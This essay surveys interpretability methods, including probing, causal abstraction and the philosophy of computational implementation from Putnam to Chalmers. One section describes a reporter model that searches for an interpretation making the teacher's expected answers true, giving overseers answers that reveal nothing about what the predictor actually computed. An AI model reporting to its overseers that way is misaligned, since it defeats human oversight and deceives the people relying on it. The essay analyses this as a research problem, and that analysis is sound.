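Othello-GPT is a real example with the same structure, with whose turn it is in place of the date. "Black" and "white" can be defined in terms of "mine" and "yours" as briefly as the reverse. "Black" and "white" seem more natural to a person looking at the board, but linear probes decode "mine" and "yours" much more accurately. People's sense of which concept is simpler was therefore a poor guide here to which map was simpler.

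*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* replies to Goodman that grue is a "small-n effect". Changing the vocabulary usually adds only a fixed amount of complexity for the translation, which matters less as the problem grows. This reply is good for large scientific theories but much less convincing for probes. The translation between "mine" and "black" is a single exclusive or, yet it accounted for most of the difference between a linear probe that worked and one that failed. The essay makes an exception for languages with different expressive power, which applies here because linear probes can't express this translation.

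Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that whether an individual model is simple depends on the encoding. They contrast this with the capacity of a whole class of models, which is how flexibly the class can fit any labels. If a class has low capacity and there is enough training data, a theorem guarantees that its members' accuracy on that data will probably be close to their accuracy on new data. Capacity need not follow the number of parameters. The functions sin(αx) have one parameter, but for any n there are n points that their signs can label in every possible way.

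Capacity is a better-defined measure, but the theorem is about whether a map will work on new data, whereas probing is meant to test whether the network, rather than the map, computes the concept. Suppose a class contains only two maps, one that replays Othello games from the activations and one that always answers "empty". Its capacity is tiny, and the theorem correctly predicts that the replaying map will work on new games, even though that map computes the whole board itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated models.

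### Letting the network set the limit

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the goal of the research should determine how expressive a probe is. If the goal is to find out what a network could use, the limit can come from the network itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. Such a probe measures usable information, where the permitted family is the set of functions that the component can compute.

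They applied this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector rᵢ by two learned matrices, K and Q, and scores every pair of words:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The attentional probe has the same form, but its matrices start with random values and are trained on sentences with known grammatical trees. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. A theorem about graphs provides an efficient way to calculate that sum.

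They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The table shows how much of that information the probe could extract at each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The total of 31.2 bits comes from a large neural probe that may have missed some information, so the shares based on it could be too high. Training made most of this information available, since an untrained network with BERT's architecture did not. When the researchers forced K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier probes, the probe extracted no more than 23 bits in English. A limit slightly tighter than the network's own would therefore have missed at least 5 bits that BERT's heads could use.

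The researchers then replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's attention heads, and no head produced a structure that closely resembled a grammatical tree. The heads could extract the trees, but the experiment gives no evidence that they do. Several heads might still each use part of the information.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar gap for linear probes. They identified features in the language model Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a probe's toxicity score but not to the model's choice of next token. Removing these features cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in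 25% of cases. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect on later tokens.

The architectural principle replaces an arbitrary limit with one that has a clear meaning, but somebody still has to choose the component. The network's final linear layer can't easily extract the colour of an Othello disc, but an MLP block can, because it can compute an exclusive or. If the component is the whole remaining network, the limit may be so loose that the probe can extract nearly everything. The principle also doesn't account for how hard it is to find the right weights. An attentional probe learns its matrices from labelled trees, but the network's training may never have led a real attention head to learn them.

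### The case for linear maps

If the component is the network's last layer, the architectural principle leads to linear probes, because that layer is linear. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give another argument. Suppose two networks give the same output scores for every input. Let h(x) and h′(x) be their final representations, with the same number of activations, and let R and R′ be the matrices that turn these into scores:

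R′h′(x) = R h(x)

If R′ has full rank, some matrix L undoes it, so h′(x) = L R h(x). If R also has full rank and the representations span the whole space, each representation is a linear function of the other. With constants added to the scores, the representations can also differ by a shift. Networks that differ only in these ways behave identically, so Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should work equally well on all their representations.

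Lee and Kondor prove that if the family of maps is also a finite-dimensional linear space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations. On 512 activations, a linear probe for one score has 513 adjustable numbers and a full quadratic probe has 131,841. Some complexity penalties, such as the nuclear norm, fail their test. If we make all the activations ten times larger, a linear probe can make the same predictions with a tenth of the nuclear norm, while its rank stays the same.

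The argument supports linear probes less strongly than it seems to. It doesn't favour degree 1 over degree 2, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries from the last one. MLP probes with a fixed number of hidden units also pass the symmetry test, because the first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. The theorem excludes them only because they don't form a linear space, since the sum of two such probes may need more hidden units.

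There is also a practical case for using linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers represented direction.

### Concepts that are not directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several language models place the numbers they add along a spiral. Recurrent networks called GRUs can store a token's position in concentric layers.

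A linear probe can identify each of seven days arranged on a circle, even though no single direction can represent them all, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the other six. No straight line can separate two concentric rings, so a linear probe fails there. A quadratic probe can separate them because it can calculate the squared distance from the centre.

Another experiment by Lee and Kondor shows that allowing quadratic probes brings back the original problem. Using three Pythia models, they tested whether probes could detect number agreement between a subject and a verb. They first trained linear probes on single words, then combined the scores for the two words. A linear combination ranked a matching pair above a mismatched one 73% to 76% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for a simple quadratic one. The subject and verb in each pair came from different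 sentences, so the network had never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agreed. The quadratic probe made that comparison itself, using the network's information about each word.

The weak version of the hypothesis has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" concepts. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis one case at a time, by specifying the model, layer, concept, data and tolerated error. The claim is then that some linear map stays within that error. Researchers have to test separately whether the network uses the information the map reads.

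## The philosophical argument that any system can be read as computing anything

Before anyone trained a probe, philosophers faced the problem of unlimited maps when they asked what makes it true that a physical object, such as a brain or a laptop, carries out a particular computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes an early answer, the simple mapping account. It says that an object carries out a computation if some map takes its physical states to the states of the computation, and the physical states follow one another in the order the computation requires. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account is attractive because a structure-preserving map is a familiar idea, but that philosophers widely reject it. The main problem is that the account puts no limit on which maps count.

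### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam showed how serious this problem is in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He was arguing against functionalism, the theory that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. The London Review of Books pointed out that this had been his own theory. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes and reconstructs the argument, which concerns finite-state automata. These have a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next.

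1. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from changing sources constantly reach it.
2. We can therefore cut any period into intervals and define one state of the rock for each interval, consisting of all the total states it passes through in that time. No two of these interval states overlap.
3. Any group of interval states is also a physical state of the rock.
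4. An object implements an automaton if some map takes its physical states to the automaton's states, and each physical state causes one that maps to the correct successor.
5. For any automaton, we can group the interval states so that they match its run.

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. From 12:00 to 12:07, the rock passes through seven one-minute interval states, s₁ to s₇. Define

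a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

and map a to A and b to B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The first premise matters because a rock that returned at 12:03 to its exact state at 12:00 would need a map that sends one physical state to both A and B.

This map is a lookup table with one entry per interval. For an arbitrary run through two states, the table needs as many bits as the run itself, so by the counting argument, finding such a map gives no information about the rock.

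A rock can't produce arbitrary outputs, so for automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the prime tester. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one behaves. Similarly, a neural network's input-output behaviour alone would determine which algorithms it implements, and examining its internals would tell us nothing more about them.

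### Searle's wall and Newman's objection

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gave a less formal version of the argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

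Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, such as one that requires causal relations among the program's states, could probably block this result. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass and somebody has to assign them. Chalmers replies that since most systems fit several computational descriptions, we do choose which one to apply, but whether a system fits a given description is objective. Similarly, a researcher chooses the concept and the family of probes, but not whether any probe in the family predicts the concept.

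Newman (1928) made the underlying point about structure much earlier, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, that is, that its parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what that relation is. Newman objected that this amounts to knowing almost nothing, because any set of pairs counts as a relation under Russell's definition, so a collection with the right number of members has whatever structure we like.

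Newman's example has four things, named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which one thing is related to each of the other three. The relation "x is a, and y is α, β or γ" produces this structure. One might object that this relation is fictitious because it only lists the pairs it connects. But the relation "x and y have names from different alphabets" connects the same pairs without listing them. Russell's defender would then have to say that only important relations count. Newman saw no way to tell important relations from trivial ones if all we know is which things they connect.

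A claim about structure is therefore substantial only if it concerns a definite relation that we haven't chosen to fit the structure. Newman proposed causal proximity as the relation, roughly whether two events happen next to each other.

### What Chalmers's conditions rule out

Chalmers also sets a causal requirement. If the computation goes from state A to state B, a system in a state that maps to A would have to go on to one that maps to B, however it reached the first state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms through four temperatures on a sunny morning. If we map the temperatures alternately to 0 and 1, the rock matches a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input, producing 0101. But a rock at the first temperature in the evening may cool instead, so the match depends on the sun rather than on the rock's state.

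Putnam argued that the rock's state a causes its state b, because an all-knowing observer could work out the next state from the present one, the laws of nature and the outside influences on the rock. Chalmers objects that these influences include ones during the next interval, which the present state doesn't determine. Putnam's map also ignores states that the automaton never reached. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, the rock needs a state for C that would lead to its state for D, even if the run was ABABABA and never reached C.

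A simple object can meet these conditions. Suppose it has a clock, which goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Let [i, j] mean that the clock is in state i and the dial in state j. We map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the run that starts from A, and [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to the run that starts from C. With enough dial settings, every state of the automaton corresponds to at least one state of the object, and every transition is reliable. Chalmers accepts that such an object implements every automaton without inputs, and concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind because each state can have only one successor.

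Inputs make the condition harder to meet, since the system must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. But a system that keeps a record of all its inputs can still meet it. We map each record to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. With a dial and an input record, the idle machine implements the prime tester. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

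Constructing that map requires running the automaton on the record. The map that recovers an Othello board by replaying the moves works the same way, with a lossless representation as the record. It is also correct for games nobody has played yet, so requiring a map to be correct for other possible inputs can't exclude it.

Chalmers's main remedy is to require the physical system's components to match those of the computation. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of parts, and a rule determines each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the input. An implementation needs a separate physical region for each part and must follow the rule for every combination of values.

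Input records are no longer enough. The automaton's rule usually requires each region's next state to depend on the other two regions, which is impossible if each region keeps only its own record. Each region would have to store the previous contents of all three regions as well as the new input. Its contents would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. The table shows what can still pass as each condition is added to the ones above it.

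| Condition | False implementation that still passes |
|---|---|
| The states match one run | Any object that never repeats a state |
| Every transition would also occur in other circumstances | An object with a clock and a dial |
| Responses to all possible inputs are correct | A system with the right outputs, an input record and a dial |
| Separate regions match the automaton's parts | A system that multiplies in size at every step |

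Chalmers thinks that the last of these systems is physically impossible but that a perfect definition would exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work out the details.

The condition on parts depends on the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers shows that the condition would add nothing if each part could correspond to an arbitrary function of the whole physical state. Yet he also suspects that the requirement is too strict, because computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place. The requirement is even harder to apply to neural networks, which can spread a concept over all the activations in a layer. Interpretability researchers therefore often use maps that mix the activations, and a theorem about networks and algorithms relies on the freedom these maps allow.

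Another proposal restricts which physical states a map may group together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith requires the grouped states to be physically similar. The rock's states at 12:00 and 12:02 need not be similar in any relevant way. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and grue raises the same doubt about concepts.

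Two weaker forms of the argument survive. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) claims only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period. Chalmers's conditions don't rule this out, because a trace includes only what actually happened. This matters if, as Bishop thinks, a mind can't depend on what would have happened otherwise. It matters less for interpretability, because researchers want to know what a network would do with other inputs. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) argues that the available theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. This is a greater concern for interpretability, because a researcher who finds one good match can't assume it is the only one.

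### When the map does the computing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from Copeland, that Putnam constructs the map after the computation is already given. People normally use a computer because they don't yet know the answer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* turns a similar idea into a test, using a waterfall as the example.

Suppose the waterfall has n possible starting states, s₁ to sₙ, and each sᵢ leads to a different final state, tᵢ. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers 1 to n, such as one that encodes good chess moves. If we label each starting state sᵢ with i and each final state tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall computes σ.

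To get a chess move from the waterfall, however, someone would have to translate a chess position into a starting state and the final state back into a move. The essay conjectures that any algorithm that plays chess using a waterfall has an equally good counterpart that takes similar time and memory and doesn't use the waterfall. If so, the translations do all the computation needed to choose the move. The conjecture assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, because a notation can also contain the answer. For example, factoring numbers is trivial if every number is written as a product of its prime factors.

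Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They call a problem L in P one of the hardest if restricted algorithms with access to a solver for L can solve every other problem in P. For example, they may limit the algorithms to memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which they believe is too little to solve every problem in P without the solver. If the only limit were polynomial time, the algorithms could ignore the solver and do the work themselves, so every problem in P would qualify.

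The essay concludes from this that, in general, calling two computations equivalent has content only if one can translate between them in a model of computation too weak to solve either problem by itself.

Linear probes on Othello-GPT do well by this standard. They read "mine" and "yours" much more accurately than Garg's simple models, which had only a record of the moves, without the flips. The standard is much less useful for easy concepts such as parts of speech, where the words themselves nearly determine the answer and almost any map can find it without the network.

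A tank of water can also pass the test. *Putnamizing the Liquid State* (Kirby, 2009) describes an experiment in which Fernando and Sojakka used one as part of a pattern recognizer. Inputs made waves from eight points, and a projector turned the ripples into an image for the researchers to read. In this approach, called reservoir computing, only a simple readout learns, while the water or a random network combines the inputs and retains traces of earlier ones. In another of Kirby's examples, a system needed a random network of only 10 cells to learn whether it had received an odd number of 1s, which no weighted sum of the bits alone can determine. Passing the test therefore shows that the network did part of the computation, but not that it learned to do it, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

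### A test on encrypted computation

An encrypted computation is a harder case because its states look like noise. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can process data without decrypting it. Suppose a player encrypts a chess position with a secret key and sends it to a computer. The computer runs a chess program on the encrypted position and returns an encrypted move, which the player decrypts. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish the computer's data from random numbers.

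The criterion still counts the computer as playing chess. The player's map consists of encryption and decryption, and the work it takes depends on the sizes of the key and the message, not on how hard it is to find a good move. In many schemes, decryption is little more than a weighted sum, a remainder after division and some rounding. These operations are far too simple to play chess, so the player relies on the computer to find the move.

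Cryptographers similarly require that the work of decryption not grow with the size of the computation. Without this rule, the computer could return the encrypted position unchanged with a copy of the chess program, and leave the player to decrypt the position and run the program.

The right map is short and fast, but practically impossible to find without the key. Trying every possible 256-bit key would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Limiting a map's complexity therefore doesn't limit the difficulty of finding it. The criterion requires only that a suitable map exists, so a system can count as performing a computation that every probe would miss.

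A key made up after the moves are known can turn any string of readings from a rock into any list of 1,000 chess moves. If both are written as binary strings of the same length, the key is a third string with a 1 wherever they differ, and flipping the rock's bits at those places produces the moves. Each move takes 12 bits to record its starting square and destination, so the key has 12,000 bits, as many as the moves themselves. Like Putnam's lookup table, it can be made only by someone who already knows the output.

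Flipping bits is also far too weak to play chess, so a limit on computing power alone doesn't exclude this key. The key fails because it has no entry for the next position. The criterion therefore needs an unlimited family of problems, a weakness the essay acknowledges. Perfect chess on an 8-by-8 board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, complexity theory treats the problem as hard only when the board can grow. For a fixed list of answers, limiting description length is the better safeguard. If the decryption method is fixed in advance, the counting argument shows that 256-bit keys can produce almost none of the possible 12,000-bit lists.

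### An interpretation that makes every answer true

Putnam used a related argument about language. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to names and sets of objects to descriptions, which makes each sentence true or false. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam held that even an ideal theory of the world would not determine a unique interpretation of its own words.

For example, suppose a diamond is in a vault and a coin is not. The sentences "the diamond is in the vault" and "the coin is not in the vault" are both true. Now let "diamond" refer to the coin, "coin" refer to the diamond, and "in the vault" mean "outside the vault". Both sentences are still true. So we can't determine which interpretation is intended from the truth of the sentences alone.

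This becomes a practical problem for AI if people train a reporter, a second model that reads a predictor's internals and answers their questions. The teacher's answers in the training data are sentences whose words can be interpreted as referring to the predictor's internal states. In the intended interpretation, "diamond" refers to whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor. But training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, so when the teacher is mistaken, training favours a wrong interpretation over the intended one.

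In the extreme case, a reporter works out what the teacher would say and then searches for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes it true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. So if the teacher's answers are consistent, the predictor only needs enough distinct states, as in Newman's argument. Every answer would then be true of the predictor's internals in the logician's sense, but people would learn nothing from it about what the predictor had worked out. Instructing the reporter to say only what is true under some interpretation can't prevent this.

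More training questions help only if the reporter has to keep the same interpretation for all of them. A reporter that may reinterpret the predictor for each question can fit any number of answers. A fixed interpretation is easier to refute, since a coincidental match will probably fail on new questions. But a new question provides no test if its answer follows logically from earlier answers, because any interpretation that makes those answers true also makes the new one true.

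One could also require the interpretation to respect causes, as Chalmers does. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam responds that causality is just another relation open to interpretation. That may be a problem for a theory that only contains the word "cause", but if a researcher changes a network's activations and observes a different output, that physical result doesn't depend on what the word refers to.

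The complexity criterion works well against a reporter that decides on its answer and then searches for an interpretation to match. Such a reporter could give the same answers without the predictor's internals, just as the chess player could do without the waterfall. The criterion doesn't catch a reporter that uses a simple map to read the wrong thing from the predictor, such as its forecast of what people will believe. The predictor has done the computing there, but the answer is about people's beliefs rather than the diamond.

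## Maps tested by intervention

Even a simple map can detect a concept that the network never uses. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed this with a skin cancer classifier whose training photographs never included a microscope lens. They inserted a lens into some of the test photographs of melanoma and trained linear probes to detect it. As the lens became a better sign of melanoma in the test photographs, its importance to the classifier, as estimated with the probe, rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts. The classifier can't have learned to rely on the lens, but it had learned to represent melanoma, which was a good clue to the lens in those photographs.

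Rane and colleagues reduce such false alarms by measuring how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. Researchers can test a map more directly by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should if they represent the concept, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Causal abstraction extends this test from single concepts to whole algorithms. It resembles Chalmers's condition that a system must also respond correctly in circumstances that never arose, but researchers can create those circumstances inside a network.

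### Swapping values inside a network

Suppose a network receives four items and must output whether (a==b)==(c==d), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first computes P = (a==b) and Q = (c==d), then checks whether P equals Q. A network might give the right answers without computing P and Q. To test whether it does compute them, we can run it on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy the value of P from the source to the base.

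| | a, b, c, d | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 8, 3, 3 | false | true | false |
| Source | 9, 9, 1, 2 | true | false | false |
| Base with P from the source | | true | true | true |

If part of the network's activations represents P, copying that part should change the answer to "true". Copying all the activations would leave the answer at "false", because the network would just finish processing the source. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching swaps in the two always have matching effects. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts.

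The part that represents P need not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input from the source should produce "true", since both inputs would then be 1. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying x₁ and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the network outputs "true".

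The function that undoes the rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations into coordinates matched to the algorithm's variables. A swap of P then has five steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Copy the coordinates for P from the source to the base.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network continue from there.
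5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues use gradient descent to find φ among all rotations. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap. It therefore optimizes φ for the same kind of test that later serves as evidence for the algorithm. The researcher chooses the algorithm first and then looks for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

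Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with 100% accuracy for P and Q in a small network trained on the equality task. They also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The algorithm's variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the coordinates they had swapped represented the two words separately and did not represent the relation between them. They could not split the equality network's representations of P and Q in this way. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a network has computed a relation or only stored what it needs to compute it later.

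### A theorem about unlimited maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The theorem covers the swaps researchers use in practice, where the swapped-in values are ones the network can reach from some input, possibly after earlier swaps.

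| Assumption | What it requires | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the inputs one by one | It leaves most activation vectors unused |
| No information lost | Different inputs have different activations at every layer | The activations determine every variable |
| Every output reachable | At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | φ⁻¹ can produce any answer |
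| Matching order | The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order it computes them | Every variable gets a coordinate, with at least one spare in each layer |
| Task solved | The network gives the right answers without swaps | φ can't correct those answers |

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. Sutter and colleagues prove the second for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues extend the result to trained ones. The third can fail because a language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare.

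The proof constructs φ layer by layer. For a layer that has to represent P, the main steps are as follows.

1. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activation vectors that they produce at this layer. Let φ give each of these vectors new coordinates, so that no two vectors have the same value in any coordinate. Every coordinate then identifies the input by itself.
2. Assign the first coordinate to P. A swap combines the source's first coordinate with the base's other coordinates. If the two inputs differ, no single input produces this combination, so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it.
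3. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. Some activation vector makes the network give that output, and so do all vectors close enough to it. There are uncountably many of these, and only countably many are already in use. We can therefore send every combination to a different unused vector that produces the right answer.
4. Define φ for all remaining vectors in a way that keeps it invertible.

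In the equality example, the first coordinate identifies the source (9, 9, 1, 2) and the others identify the base (5, 8, 3, 3). φ⁻¹ uses them to compute that P and Q are both true after the swap, then returns activations that make the network answer "true". This works whether or not the network ever computed P, because the map contains the algorithm and uses the rest of the network only to produce the answer. As a lookup table, such a map needs an entry for every ordered pair of different inputs, or 999,000 entries for 1,000 inputs.

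The fifth assumption matters only when there is no swap, because φ⁻¹ then undoes φ and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy measures answers after swaps, and the third step doesn't require the network to be good at the task. The construction therefore suggests that a network that can't do the task could still score 100%.

### Complex maps on trained and untrained networks

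Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The simplest used individual neurons, and the linear maps were essentially rotations. The non-linear maps were RevNets, neural networks designed to be invertible, which the researchers could make more complex by adding or widening layers.

The experiments began with a small network that solved the equality task with over 99% accuracy. Linear maps were much less successful at swapping P and Q in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the network represents P and Q early and no longer does by the third layer. With RevNet maps, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer. On a copy of the network with random weights, the most complex RevNet still reached more than 80%.

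None of the maps tested worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item, a, and does everything else in a single step, so a swap replaces a itself. Accuracy stayed around 50%, even though the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the information about a. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, most likely because it was too small to represent the map in the proof.

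The activations suggest why this map would have to be so complex. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between inputs with the same values of P and Q, and between inputs with different values. The second distance was about twice the first at the input, 19 times at the first layer and 45 times at the third. The network had made the exact value of a hard to recover while keeping the values of P and Q easy to distinguish. The RevNet's limited size therefore accidentally limited the map's complexity, and the result was sensible because the network represents P and Q in a much more usable form than a.

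The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name, B, for ABAB and the first name, A, for ABBA.

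Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets reached about 100% on untrained models of every size. RevNets did slightly worse on the two small models after training, possibly because the activations of small models tend to bunch together in a few directions late in training.

The complexity needed for a high score was much more informative than the best score. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers scored that well only later in training, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. Simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. An accuracy-complexity curve, as in Pareto probing, would show this change, but the score of the most complex map does not.

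Linear maps followed the model's own accuracy more closely than RevNets did, but sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. They are inclined to trust the linear results here but acknowledge they can't formally justify doing so.

A low score is not conclusive either. One of five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random seed, learned the task, but even complex maps failed to align with it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map poorly. In another run, the map's training loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so stopping before the drop would have given a misleadingly low score.

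The clearest comparison used networks with a known algorithm inside. Let P, Q and R each say whether a pair of items matches. Two algorithms always give the same output:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The first algorithm computes the intermediate values "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the second computes "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to represent the first pair of values in its second layer, and another to represent the second pair. In that layer, linear maps scored about 100% for the algorithm each network had learned, but only about 75% for the wrong algorithm on the first network and 65% on the second. RevNets scored almost equally well for both algorithms, so their scores didn't show which one a network used.

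This is good evidence that restricting the map can make the test meaningful. But training had put each value into its own set of neurons, which suits linear maps perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show that linear maps would identify an algorithm when the network stores its values non-linearly.

### Testing maps on new inputs

The theorem shows only that a map exists, as Sutter and colleagues point out. They describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

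In the main language model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with test names that did not appear in training. On the untrained model, even a 16-layer RevNet failed. On the trained model, RevNets still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. In the main experiment, the maps for the untrained model had probably memorized something about each name, much as probes memorize word types in a control task.

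Testing on new names therefore separated the trained model from the untrained one without any limit on the map's complexity. This answers the most extreme form of the theorem, but a map that has learned a general rule can still pass the test. The equality task used vectors of random numbers, so the test inputs were always new and memorizing old ones would have helped little. A RevNet still scored over 80% on the untrained network, so it must have learned to do much of the comparison itself, like a probe that replays Othello games by the rules.

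The test also depends on knowing what to leave out of the training data. Testing on new sentences didn't expose the maps on untrained language models, but testing on new names did. Correlations in the data can cause a similar problem even with a very simple map. Suppose a network copies its first input to the output and ignores its second, but the two inputs are equal in all the data. An algorithm that copies the second input will pass every swap, and only an input where the two differ can reveal the mistake.

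### Simple directions that mislead

Restricting φ to rotations prevents it from containing an arbitrary algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses what φ finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a problem that can occur with a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_source and p_base be the positions of the source's and the base's activations along it. A swap along v changes the base's activations h to

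h + (p_source − p_base)v

Suppose there are two activations. The first is +1 for the source and −1 for the base, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. Swapping either activation alone therefore has no effect on the output. The direction halfway between them is v = (1, 1)/√2. The source is at 1/√2 along v and the base is at −1/√2, so a swap along v adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base, which changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second activation is now 1 and can change the output.

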